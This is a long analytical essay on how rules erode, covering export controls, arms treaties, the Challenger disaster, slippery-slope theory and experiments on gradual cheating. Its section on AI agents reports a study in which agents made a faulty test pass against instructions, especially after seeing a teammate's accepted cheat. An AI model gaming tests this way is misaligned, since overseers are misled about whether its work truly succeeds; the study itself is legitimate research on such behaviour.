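Keeping pace with faster computers does not explain increases this large. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, they can search keys one bit longer in the same time every eighteen months, or four bits longer between 1992 and 1998. The government allowed keys sixteen bits longer, which multiplied the number of possible keys by 65,536. The entire rise in the computer limit, from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS, was only about ten doublings. The better argument for the change was that the limit on encryption no longer served its purpose.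 Foreign companies sold strong encryption anyway, and students were becoming able to break the keys that an American agency could break. By 2000 the government had in effect given up the numerical limit, although it kept the review and some controls on sales to foreign governments.

### Whether a moving number is a bright line

At any given time, an exporter could calculate a machine's MTOPS score and know whether it needed a licence. Over several years, though, the limit worked more like a standard than a fixed rule, because officials based each new number on what they judged to be "widely available" and "controllable", and they never defined either term. Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the 190,000 figure on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on military uses.

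Keeping the limit at 195 would have been worse, because it would soon have required licences for home computers and given exporters and officials good reason to ignore it. Even with regular revisions, the government lost track of some figures. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security found that it had "repeatedly overlooked" a 500 MTOPS threshold in its rules on processing licences while raising the others.

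Congress could have written the adjustment into the rule, for instance by setting the limit at ten times the speed of the best-selling processor. Officials would then have had to measure processor speeds, but not decide each time how much to raise the limit. The limit would still have been based on the market rather than the danger, a problem that arose again with US limits on AI chips for China.

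The parts of the system that did not depend on speed changed less. The 1998 act barred the President from taking China or Russia off the list of covered countries, and both were still in tier 3 in 2002. The limit for tier 4 stayed at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of a 386. By then practically every computer on the market exceeded it, so it amounted to a ban on computers and did not need updating. When the unit changed in 2006, the bureau calculated a 386's score under the new formula and set that limit at 0.00001.

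## Arms treaties loosened by reinterpretation, waiver and exit, 1972 to 2026

The limit on computer exports had to rise because computers kept getting faster. Most arms agreements in force since 1972 ban kinds of weapon or customer, so a government that wants more freedom cannot simply raise a numerical limit. Governments have instead reinterpreted the text, exempted a favoured country, moved a weapon into a less restricted category, relied on an exception in the original text, or withdrawn.

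### Star Wars and Agreed Statement D

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming nuclear missiles. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep very few of these systems, because each would otherwise build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers.

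In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to defend the whole country against missiles using technologies such as space-based lasers. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty permitted testing and development of systems using "new physical concepts" and ruled out only their deployment. Until then the administration had told Congress that the treaty banned testing and development too. In *Meeting with the National Security Planning Group*, a memo for a meeting five days later, McFarlane (1985) wrote that the new reading "came to light" while officials were looking for the boundaries of SDI research.

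The two readings of the ABM Treaty overlapped more than the dispute over them suggested. *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) traces the dispute to a single class of systems, listed in the last row of this table.

| System | Develop and test, traditional reading | Develop and test, broad reading | Deploy, either reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed on land, using interceptors, launchers and radars | Yes, at agreed test ranges | Yes, at agreed test ranges | At one site |
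| Fixed on land, using new technology | Yes, at agreed test ranges | Yes | Not without a new agreement |
| Mobile or in space, using interceptors, launchers or radars | No | No | No |
| Mobile or in space, using new technology | No | Yes | Not without a new agreement |

Article II of the ABM Treaty defines an "ABM system" as a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. If anything that does this job counts, a laser in orbit is an ABM system and Article V forbids testing it. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the definition covered only the types of component that existed in 1972, which would put the laser outside Article V. But on his reading, the word "currently" would have no purpose.

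Sofaer's side relied mainly on a separate clause in the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). Under Agreed Statement D, the parties would discuss specific limits on ABM systems "based on other physical principles" if such systems were "created in the future". Nitze, in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a memo written the day after McFarlane's broadcast, noted that both governments took "create" to include research, development and testing. On the broad reading, the statement therefore allowed the parties to create such systems anywhere and barred only their deployment. Minority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee added a good argument in a study summarised in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, which was that the negotiators would not have needed Statement D if the treaty's articles already covered future technology.

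The statement begins "In order to insure fulfillment of the obligation not to deploy ABM systems", which suggests that the drafters thought the obligation already existed and were adding a procedure in case someone invented a new kind of system. They also wrote of "ABM systems" based on other principles, which makes no sense if only the 1972 components can make up an ABM system. The statement still serves a purpose on the traditional reading, because the parties may lawfully develop and test new fixed land-based systems and would then need to discuss them.

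The State Department's (1972) explanation of the treaty, given when it sent the treaty to the President for transmission to the Senate, also supports the traditional reading. The department wrote that Article II defines an ABM system "in terms of its function". It did not say explicitly that testing a laser in space was illegal, and its passage on future systems mentions only deployment. But the functional definition, combined with the department's account of Article V, implies the traditional reading.

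The secret negotiating record was less clear. Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, wrote that the Soviet Union had resisted American proposals for strict controls on futuristic systems and had only reluctantly accepted a limit on deploying them. Senator Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, reviewed the same papers and reported in March 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says* reports that he conceded "some ambiguities" but found substantial evidence that the Soviet Union had agreed to the testing ban. He also found Sofaer wrong about what the Senate had heard in 1972 and about how the two governments had behaved since. Sofaer admitted that his review of the Senate record had been "incomplete" and blamed young lawyers on his staff, but he still maintained that the Soviet Union had never agreed to the ban.

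Nitze had also warned that if the United States read Statement D on its own, it would find it harder to object to the radar Moscow was building at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Washington said the radar was illegal, an accusation that relied on reading another agreed statement in the light of the treaty's overall purpose. Moscow defended the radar by reading that statement on its own.

### A reading that nobody used

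Allies and members of Congress protested at once, and the administration retreated within a week. The White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), a presidential directive of 11 October, called the broad reading "fully justified" but kept SDI within the restrictive one. Reagan wrote that this made the question moot, but he left open the possibility of revisiting it once the research had advanced. Congress then removed that option for the time being by refusing to fund any test that only the broad reading would have allowed.

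By this time, senators were at least as worried about the legal theory behind the reading as about missile defence. In *The Treaty Power*, Biden and Ritch recount how Sofaer's argument changed as his account of the 1972 hearings was discredited. He now held that the Senate consents to the treaty itself, "irrespective of the explanations" it has been given. The White House later refined this, holding that an explanation would bind a president only if the Senate had generally understood it, clearly intended it and relied on it. Biden and Ritch object that nobody could prove this about a hundred senators, least of all on points so uncontroversial that none of them had asked. They were not neutral, since Joseph Biden, then a senator, had sponsored the response.

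That response was a condition that the Senate attached in May 1988 to its approval of a different treaty, on intermediate-range missiles. Under the condition:

- the United States must interpret the treaty according to the understanding that the President and the Senate shared when the Senate approved it;
- that understanding rests first on the text and then on the executive's authoritative explanations to the Senate;
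- the government may adopt a different interpretation only if the Senate approves a new treaty or protocol, or Congress passes a statute.

Reagan ratified the treaty but rejected the principle in his message to the Senate, published by the Reagan Library (1988). He argued that a treaty could end up with one meaning under international law and a stricter one at home, leaving only the United States bound by the stricter meaning. The worry is fair in theory, but Biden and Ritch reply that the administration never produced a real example, and that in the ABM case the United States, not its treaty partner, wanted the looser version. Ten years later, the Senate affirmed that the same principles apply to all treaties (Congressional Record, 1998).

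The Clinton administration officially abandoned the broad reading in July 1993. Its letter, reported in *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation* (Malamud, 1993), called the traditional reading correct and applied the ban on mobile and space-based systems "without regard to the technology utilized". Because the treaty's text had never changed, the government could return to the traditional reading without anyone's consent.

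In 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Article XV let either party withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and required the notice to state those events. The State Department's *U.S. Diplomatic Notes on ABM Treaty* (2001) cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles to hostile states and groups. Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, added that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue states". The terrorists of September 2001 had used airliners, but Article XV left the judgement to the departing government. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision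 to withdraw*, accepted that the United States had the right to leave but called the decision a mistake.

The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Within days, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, builders broke ground in Alaska on a missile defence site that the treaty had banned. Even the broad reading of the treaty would not have permitted the site. The Senate's condition could not have prevented the withdrawal, because it restricts only how a president interprets a treaty.

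### India and the nuclear suppliers

Exporting countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group's guidelines are not legally binding. In 1992 it required "full-scope" safeguards from any buyer other than the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises. These safeguards meant international inspection of all the buyer's nuclear material, not just the goods it was buying. India, which never joined the NPT, could not accept them without giving up its weapons programme.

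Suppliers had found ways round the rule before anyone proposed a waiver. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Indian Deal and Its Impact* describes how other countries fuelled Tarapur, a power station that the United States had built and then stopped supplying. France provided fuel, with quiet American help, until the 1992 decision. China, not yet a member, supplied it from 1994 until it joined in 2004. Russia then offered to supply fuel and, despite American objections, signed a contract in 2006, days before President Bush arrived in India to pursue his own nuclear deal.

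The American proposal for a waiver reached the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2008. India offered to open its civilian reactors, but not its military ones, to inspection and to continue a voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. Several small countries wanted more, and according to the Pacific Forum (2019), the main dispute in Vienna was whether the waiver should end all cooperation automatically if India tested again. Switzerland and New Zealand accepted a revised text, which left Austria and Ireland as the last holdouts. India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, helped end the talks with a statement reaffirming India's commitment to non-proliferation and disarmament. According to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008), the group adopted the waiver by consensus on 6 September.

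The Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver left the 1992 rule in place for everyone else. Its key sentence begins with "Notwithstanding", cites the paragraphs that contain the rule, and then permits exports to India's inspected civilian programme. The waiver makes no direct reference to future nuclear tests, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) pointed out. The members approved it "without prejudice to national positions", so each supplier could decide for itself what to do after a test; American law, for example, would end cooperation.

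Dhanapala, a former UN disarmament chief, and Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, called the US-India nuclear deal "a nonproliferation disaster" (2008). One of the critics' main arguments was that importing uranium would let India use more of its own for bombs. To illustrate with invented figures, if India mined 400 tonnes a year and its power stations burned all of it, importing 300 tonnes for the inspected stations would free 300 tonnes of Indian uranium for bombs. Inspections could not prevent this, because India would not be diverting any imported uranium from civilian sites.

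The other argument was about precedent. Warburg reports in the *Nonproliferation Review* that Pakistan asked Washington for a similar exemption and then contracted to buy reactors from China, while Iranian negotiators cited India's treatment when resisting UN sanctions.

Neither argument can be tested cleanly. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2009 and about 180 in 2025. Pakistan, which had no waiver, went from about 60 to about 170 over the same period, so India's growth may have had little to do with imported uranium. China had been building a reactor in Pakistan since the 1990s and presented later sales as part of that arrangement. Iran would have resisted sanctions in any case. The waiver gave Pakistan and Iran a talking point, but it's hard to show that it changed what they did.

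Supporters can point to more definite results. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) argues that the deal rescued an Indian nuclear programme that was running out of fuel, and turned India from a target of American non-proliferation policy into a partner. South Asian Voices reports that joint exercises and arms sales grew in the following decade, and argues that relations would almost certainly have been cooler without the deal. The commercial gains were smaller. Warburg cites claims that American nuclear sales to India could be worth up to $150 billion, but India's liability law deterred foreign suppliers, and no American company had built a reactor under the deal by early 2026.

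India still benefits from the waiver but is not a member of the group. The EurAsian Times (2026) reports that China has in effect made Indian membership conditional on admitting Pakistan at the same time. The consensus rule that Washington had to satisfy in 2008 now allows China to block India's admission, but it also allows any single member to stop the group from revoking the waiver.

### When a drone counts as a missile

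The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is another voluntary arrangement among exporters, set up in 1987 and now with 35 members. They agreed to a "strong presumption of denial" for exports in Category I, which covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A simple nuclear warhead would weigh roughly 500 kilograms. Members decide case by case on the less capable systems in Category II. The arrangement does not cover manned aircraft.

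When the Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987, few people expected large drones that could fire missiles and fly home. The MQ-9 Reaper, an armed American drone, easily passes both Category I thresholds, so under the regime's guidelines the United States was supposed to refuse almost every request for one. In March 2018 it proposed changing the guidelines, but the members, who decide by consensus, did not adopt the proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, the United States acted alone from July 2020, treating a "carefully selected subset" of Category I drones, none able to exceed 800 kilometres per hour, as if they belonged to Category II. The Biden administration kept the policy.

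The government had redrawn the category by speed, which had some bearing on the danger, though a slow drone can also carry a warhead. Cruise missiles of the kind the MTCR was meant to contain mostly fly at around 800 kilometres per hour or more, while the Reaper, a propeller aircraft, cannot reach 500.

The next change removed that line. On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. According to CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, the drones concerned no longer face a presumption of denial. The department promised to review each sale under its general policy on arms transfers, which considers non-proliferation among other factors. A Reuters report in *The Jerusalem Post* said that the change "unlocks the sale" of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia. But the Reaper was already slow enough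 to qualify under the 2020 policy, so the 2025 decision mostly spared it a layer of missile-control review and probably made more difference for faster, jet-powered drones.

The department gave commercial and military reasons. In a statement quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, it said it wanted "predictable and reliable delivery" to foreign partners and more competitive American manufacturers. An unnamed official spoke of no longer ceding the market to Turkey and China. China has never joined the MTCR, so buyers refused by the United States often turned to China. The CSIS paper considers the change too modest and favours supplying allies with more capable missiles as well. The Washington Institute's *How Washington’s Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* also welcomes the change but calls for updated non-proliferation standards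 and safeguards alongside it.

The US government called this a reinterpretation, but it changed the Reaper's category. Comparing the Reaper with a fighter is reasonable to a point, since an F-16 can carry a bigger bomb and the MTCR never restricted it. However, the guidelines expressly include drones and exclude manned aircraft. If one member can decide by itself that a listed item belongs on the other side of that division, Russia, also a member, can do the same for its own products. The guidelines provide no court or inspectorate to challenge such a decision.

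### Police, war and the gas in the theatre

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in January 1993, forbids chemical weapons "under any circumstances", including in retaliation, in an attempt to avoid the loopholes of the Geneva Protocol. Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Because the Convention uses this general definition instead of listing every banned substance, it covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. The ban therefore depends heavily on the permitted purposes, which include "law enforcement including domestic riot control".

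The convention defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as chemicals whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends, and bans them as a method of warfare. It does not define law enforcement. Some governments and lawyers concluded that police could use only riot control agents. Others pointed to the word "including", which implies that law enforcement is wider than riot control, and argued that police could use stronger chemicals too.

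On 23 October 2002 about 40 Chechen militants with explosives took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and threatened to kill everyone. Three days later Russian forces pumped an aerosol into the building to knock out the people inside, then stormed it and killed the attackers. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the chemical and the lack of prompt treatment. Russia's health minister said the aerosol was based on fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. Ten years later, British government chemists who tested survivors' clothing and urine reported traces of two fentanyl-type drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil.

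Russia regarded the operation as law enforcement, and no other government formally challenged it under the convention. In its ruling on the deaths, *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas, given the threat to the hostages, but found that the authorities had violated the right to life by planning the rescue and the medical care badly. The court was applying human rights law, so it did not decide what the chemical convention allows.

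Fentanyl and similar drugs act on the central nervous system, and a dose that makes one person unconscious can stop another from breathing. A doctor can adjust the dose for each patient, but in a theatre someone near a vent breathes in far more than someone in the balcony. This was the practical argument for closing the exception. Arms control specialists also feared that armies would develop such agents under the label of police work and then find them useful in war.

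On 1 December 2021 the convention's members voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, to adopt an "understanding" that spraying these drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia and the other opponents argued that the majority was changing the convention by a vote when it should have used the amendment procedure.

They had a point about the form, because under the general law of treaties a later agreement on what a text means carries great weight if the parties actually agree, and here some of them plainly did not. So it is doubtful whether the understanding binds Russia. Governments that accept it, though, must not make or keep stocks of such a drug for spraying, because if spraying is not a permitted purpose, those stocks are chemical weapons under Article II. The decision does not cover drugs that police might inject or fire in darts.

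Here a majority of governments used a new interpretation to tighten a treaty without changing its text, whereas the Reagan administration had used one in 1985 to loosen a treaty. Both faced similar complaints that they had bypassed the people who should have been consulted.

### Leaving the landmine ban

The 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines draws about as bright a line as a treaty can. Members promise never to use, make, keep or transfer such mines "under any circumstances", and they may not attach reservations. Russia, China and the United States never joined.

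Article 20 allows a member to leave six months after it sends a full explanation of its reasons to the other members, the UN and the Security Council. If the country is in an armed conflict when the six months run out, it remains bound until the conflict ends. The drafters wanted to prevent members from abandoning the promise just when it became hard to keep.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty, and in April Finland said it intended to withdraw too. All five countries border Russia and said the military threat had grown sharply since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They wanted to be free to use mines to slow an attacking army, as Russia was doing in Ukraine, and promised to keep to the general laws of war, which require armies to protect civilians.

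| Country | Notified the UN | No longer bound from |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The Red Cross and anti-mine campaigners replied that governments wrote the ban with war in mind, so a greater risk of war is no reason to drop it. They also pointed out that civilians make up more than four-fifths of recorded mine casualties, many of them killed or injured long after the fighting has stopped. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay in the treaty.

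Under the wartime clause, a government that thinks it may be attacked in a few years, and may then want mines, has to leave the treaty while it is still at peace. This effect was probably unintended. The clause may well have kept Ukraine formally bound, but it also gave Ukraine's neighbours a reason to leave quickly.

President Zelensky signed a decree in June 2025 to withdraw Ukraine from the convention, but a formal notice of withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended. In July Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the convention. The United States had by then agreed to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, which a member may not accept.

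The convention has no provision for suspension, and other members objected on that ground. Ukraine's legal case looks weak. Its best argument is that general treaty law lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, and hardly anyone expected a Russian invasion when Ukraine joined in 2005. But the change must be one that the parties did not foresee, and the drafters foresaw war clearly enough to write a rule about withdrawing during one. Allowing suspension would also make that rule pointless. The convention has no court to rule on the question, and its members have been reluctant to press a country under invasion.

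### What remained in force

| Change | What the rule still forbade | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Broad reading of the ABM Treaty, 1985 | In practice, everything it had forbidden before | The President, but Congress withheld the money |
| Nuclear waiver for India, 2008 | Sales to other states without full safeguards, and to India's military programme | Every member of the suppliers' group |
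| Drone categories, 2020 and 2025 | Formally, everything; in American practice, much less for large drones | The US government |
| Law-enforcement exception, 1993 | Chemical weapons in war; since 2021, for most of those voting, aerosolised drugs in police hands too | The negotiating states, in advance |
| Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, 2002 | Nothing | The US government |
| Withdrawals from the landmine ban, from 2025 | Everything, for about 160 remaining members | Each departing government |

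The number of governments that had to agree visibly affected the terms. India had to open civilian reactors to inspection and restate its moratorium on testing to get its waiver, because any one supplier country could have blocked the waiver. The United States adopted its drone policy without seeking other governments' approval and attached no comparable conditions.

An exit does more damage to a treaty between two parties than to one with many. The ABM Treaty was in substance a bargain between two powers, so one power's withdrawal effectively ended it. Five countries have left the landmine ban, but the remaining parties, including Norway, are still bound by it. The withdrawals do weaken the ban along Russia's border, where governments thought they were most likely to need mines.

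## Research on why small steps go unnoticed, 1996 to 2026

The governments that left the landmine ban announced their decisions and gave reasons. By contrast, nobody at NASA, the American space agency, decided to drop the principle that hot gas must not reach the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, but engineers and managers came to treat some damage to the seals as normal. In January 1986 a seal failed and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

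### How burnt seals became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) traces how this happened in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996. She began with three controversial decisions that looked like rule violations, including NASA's use of waivers. She found that all three complied fully with NASA's rules, as she recalls in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

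Each booster joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary one and a backup. The designers assumed that hot gas would never damage either. The baseline then moved in steps:

1. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring.
2. They blamed the heat-resistant putty that shielded the rings, and adjusted it.
3. They also cut material out of test rings and found that a ring could lose more than 0.053 inches and still seal. The damage now seemed to fall within a safety margin, and the formal review before the next launch accepted it.
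4. Further flights came back with similar damage, so engineers began to expect it. Worse damage still worried them, but they dealt with it in the same way, by explaining it, testing and accepting it.
5. In 1985 gas burned right through a primary ring and started on the backup. NASA formally barred further launches until someone solved the problem, then waived the bar for every later flight, including *Challenger*'s last.

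Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance". The acceptable amount of erosion had risen from none to roughly the worst that had not yet caused harm. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected to the talk of a safety margin because the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant the engineers had misunderstood something.

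The night before the Challenger launch, the forecast was for temperatures below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the seal temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA's written criteria allowed launches down to 31°F, so the engineers were proposing a new limit hours before launch. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. Psych Safety's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how "a no-go below 53°F" became the view that colder was "in the direction of badness". That change turned a rule into a standard, and Thiokol's managers then approved the launch.

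The officials who gave the final go-ahead did not know that the engineers had objected. Specialists knew about the damage in detail, but each level of review passed a shorter account to the level above. Vaughan calls this kind of failure "structural secrecy", meaning that the division of labour and the chain of command keep information from people who need it, even if nobody is hiding anything. Researchers have since used the idea to explain incomplete changelogs at AI companies.

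Vaughan's account is persuasive about NASA, but she studied the agency because a shuttle had been lost. Many organisations presumably accept small anomalies for years and are right to do so. In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* after again growing used to a recurring fault, in this case foam breaking off and hitting the shuttle. This strengthens her case somewhat, but both accidents happened at the same agency.

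### How one step can lead to the next

Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, asks when one decision makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a second one. He argues that this can happen even if there is a good distinction between the two, because the outcome depends on whether voters, judges and legislators draw it. His running example is whether registering guns could lead to confiscating them. The first six rows of the table follow that example, and the last three illustrate other mechanisms he discusses.

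| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Lower cost | A gun register tells the police whose homes to search, so confiscation becomes cheaper |
| Another legal rule | The register may also give the police legal grounds for those searches |
| Changed attitudes | Once owners have to register, voters start to see owning a gun as a privilege |
| Tolerance of small changes | Busy voters ignore registration, then a fee, then a limit on numbers, and end up close to a ban |
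| Political power | The paperwork puts people off buying guns, so fewer voters have a reason to oppose a ban |
| Political momentum | Gun control groups win on registration, and legislators take their next bill more seriously |
| Equal treatment | A state funds secular private schools, and a court rules that it must fund religious ones too |
| Burden of a middle rule | Judges find it so hard to decide what is obscene that they consider protecting all of it |
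| Enforcement | Drivers ignore a mild speed limit, and voters who could have lived without one demand cameras |

The obscenity example is real. *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, part of the Volokh Conspiracy's serialised version of the article, notes that the US Supreme Court once came within one vote of dropping the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test was so hard to apply. Volokh finds only the first two mechanisms in the table fairly plausible for guns.

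He also describes when slippage is unlikely. Suppose voters are well informed and have time to think, and each has a favourite level of gun control and likes other levels less the further they are from it. Then a ban that lacks a majority today will still lack one tomorrow, whether or not registration passes. Slippage becomes more likely when people ignore small changes, take their cue from existing law, or prefer either extreme to the middle. The voter in the last row of the table prefers the extremes, and would accept no speed limit or an enforced one but dislikes a limit that everyone breaks.

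A first step can even make the second less likely. Volokh suggests that neither side gains momentum from a compromise that gives both sides something. A constitutional right that rules out gun confiscation may also make gun registration safer to accept.

Even after both steps have happened, it is hard to show that the first led to the second. In 1993, when the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, was restricting cigarette machines, one of its officials denied that there was a "slippery slope" towards a total ban on smoking in public places. The commission later enacted that ban, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* points out. But growing worry about second-hand smoke might have led to the ban anyway. Similarly, American drone policy made an exception for slow drones in 2020 before the wider change of 2025, but competition from Turkey and China could have led to the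 second step without the first.

### Experiments on gradual cheating

The best-known experiment on whether people overlook gradual misconduct has not held up. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), Gino and Bazerman showed 76 people pictures of a jar containing about $10 in pennies, each with someone's estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the true amount. They earned 4 per cent of every estimate they approved, but a computer checked one in ten estimates and fined them $5 for approving a bad one.

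For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. From round 11 on, both groups saw the same estimates. The gradual group approved 52 per cent of these inflated estimates, and the other group approved 24 per cent. The financial incentive hardly explains this difference, since approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and carried an average fine of 50 cents.

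In a second study, 74 people made their own estimates after twelve rounds and earned money for accuracy. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the other group's $10.23, which suggested that the slow increase had shifted what people actually saw.

Bazerman no longer stands by the paper. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind Gino's joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, which did not confirm the original result. He added that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all the studies and that he had never had the raw data. A Harvard investigation found that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, according to *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, an *Atlantic* article reprinted by Magzter. Gino denies wrongdoing. The 52 and 24 per cent figures are therefore poor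 evidence, though people still cite them.

In four experiments reported in *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) found that people whose opportunities to gain by cheating grew in steps cheated about twice as often as people who met a large opportunity at once. The proposed explanation is "moral disengagement", in which people easily excuse a small lapse and can then reuse the excuse for a larger one. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, also found that gradual change helps people move to cheating continuously, and that moral disengagement accounts for part of the effect.

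Experiments on bribery found the opposite. In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Köbis and colleagues had participants play company bosses competing for a public contract. According to Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, some could first invite the official to a banquet, which won them half of all tied bids, and later offer a trip to Paris, which won them every tie. Others could only offer the trip. In four experiments, people were more likely to offer the large bribe when they could do so straight away. This may be because a person who bribes in stages has to justify it to himself twice. Together with the Welsh results, these findings suggest that gradual temptation does more harm in some settings than in others, but researchers cannot yet say which.

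### Categories that widen and shrink

What people count as a violation can also change with how often they see one. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed participants 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half fell from 50 to 6 per cent, and they began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, as threatening faces and unethical research proposals became rarer, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening and harmless proposals as unethical. Warning people about the effect, or paying them to resist it, did not eliminate it.

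This effect makes rules stricter. An ethics committee that rarely sees a bad proposal may start rejecting mildly awkward ones. But the effect also works in reverse. Scientific American reports that people's idea of "blue" narrowed when blue dots became more common. A committee that sees bad proposals every week might therefore let borderline ones through, much as NASA's engineers stopped worrying about a form of damage they saw often.

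Levari's colour result has replicated in two experiments, reported in a 2025 conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*. However, research on visual search usually finds the opposite: people miss rare targets, such as tumours on a scan. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people learn after each judgement if they were right. Reviewers of safety rules seldom get such feedback, so Levari's finding may fit them better, but nobody has tested it on them.

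### Cheating among AI agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026), by a researcher at Harvard Business School, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents built on six commercial models. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Each agent had to write a program and check it against some tests, one of which was faulty and failed every correct program. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task that could not be completed. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

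In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier work, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. The results below come from separate experiments with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
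| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat, plus a teammate's warning in the chat | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, plus the same warning | 82% |

Acceptance of a teammate's cheat clearly affected whether agents copied it. Volokh expects a similar effect on voters, who may infer from a law's existence that the reasons behind it are sound. But the cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that honest code could not, which probably explains why many copied it even after it was rejected.

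Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Cheating also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had an accepted cheat in view.

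Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. The cheat did not grow from one round to the next, so the experiments are about precedent and provide little evidence about gradual change. They fit Schelling's remark that a trespass becomes a precedent if nobody objects, except that in the experiments an objection often came too late.

### From laboratories to institutions

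Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's theory to AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They compare *Challenger* with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Boeing's case shows drift in small steps particularly well. The software that pushed the aircraft's nose down began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing gradually gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change passed an assessment.

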